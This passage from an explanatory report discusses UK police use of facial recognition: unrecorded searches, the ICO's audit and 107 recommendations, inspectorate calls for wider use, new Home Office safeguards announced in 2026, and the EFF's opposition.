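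Police also did not always record their use of the software. This weakens the claim that there have been no wrongful arrests, because a wrongful arrest cannot be traced to a search if nobody recorded that the search made the person a suspect. Arrests are also a narrow measure of harm. Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

The ICO found similar weaknesses when it audited five forces. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the regulator made 107 recommendations and that the forces accepted each of them in full or in part. The ICO intends the recommendations to guide every force that uses face recognition.

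In 2025 the inspectorate itself urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check images against the national database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). More searches may solve more crimes, but they also give officers more candidates to check.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced new laws on police use of facial recognition. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog. Some opponents would reject even a well-regulated system. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) sets out the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that police face recognition is too dangerous whether or not it is accurate. Equal error rates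 would not answer that objection, but a watchdog with access to complete search records could at least find out how often a false match leads police to an innocent person.
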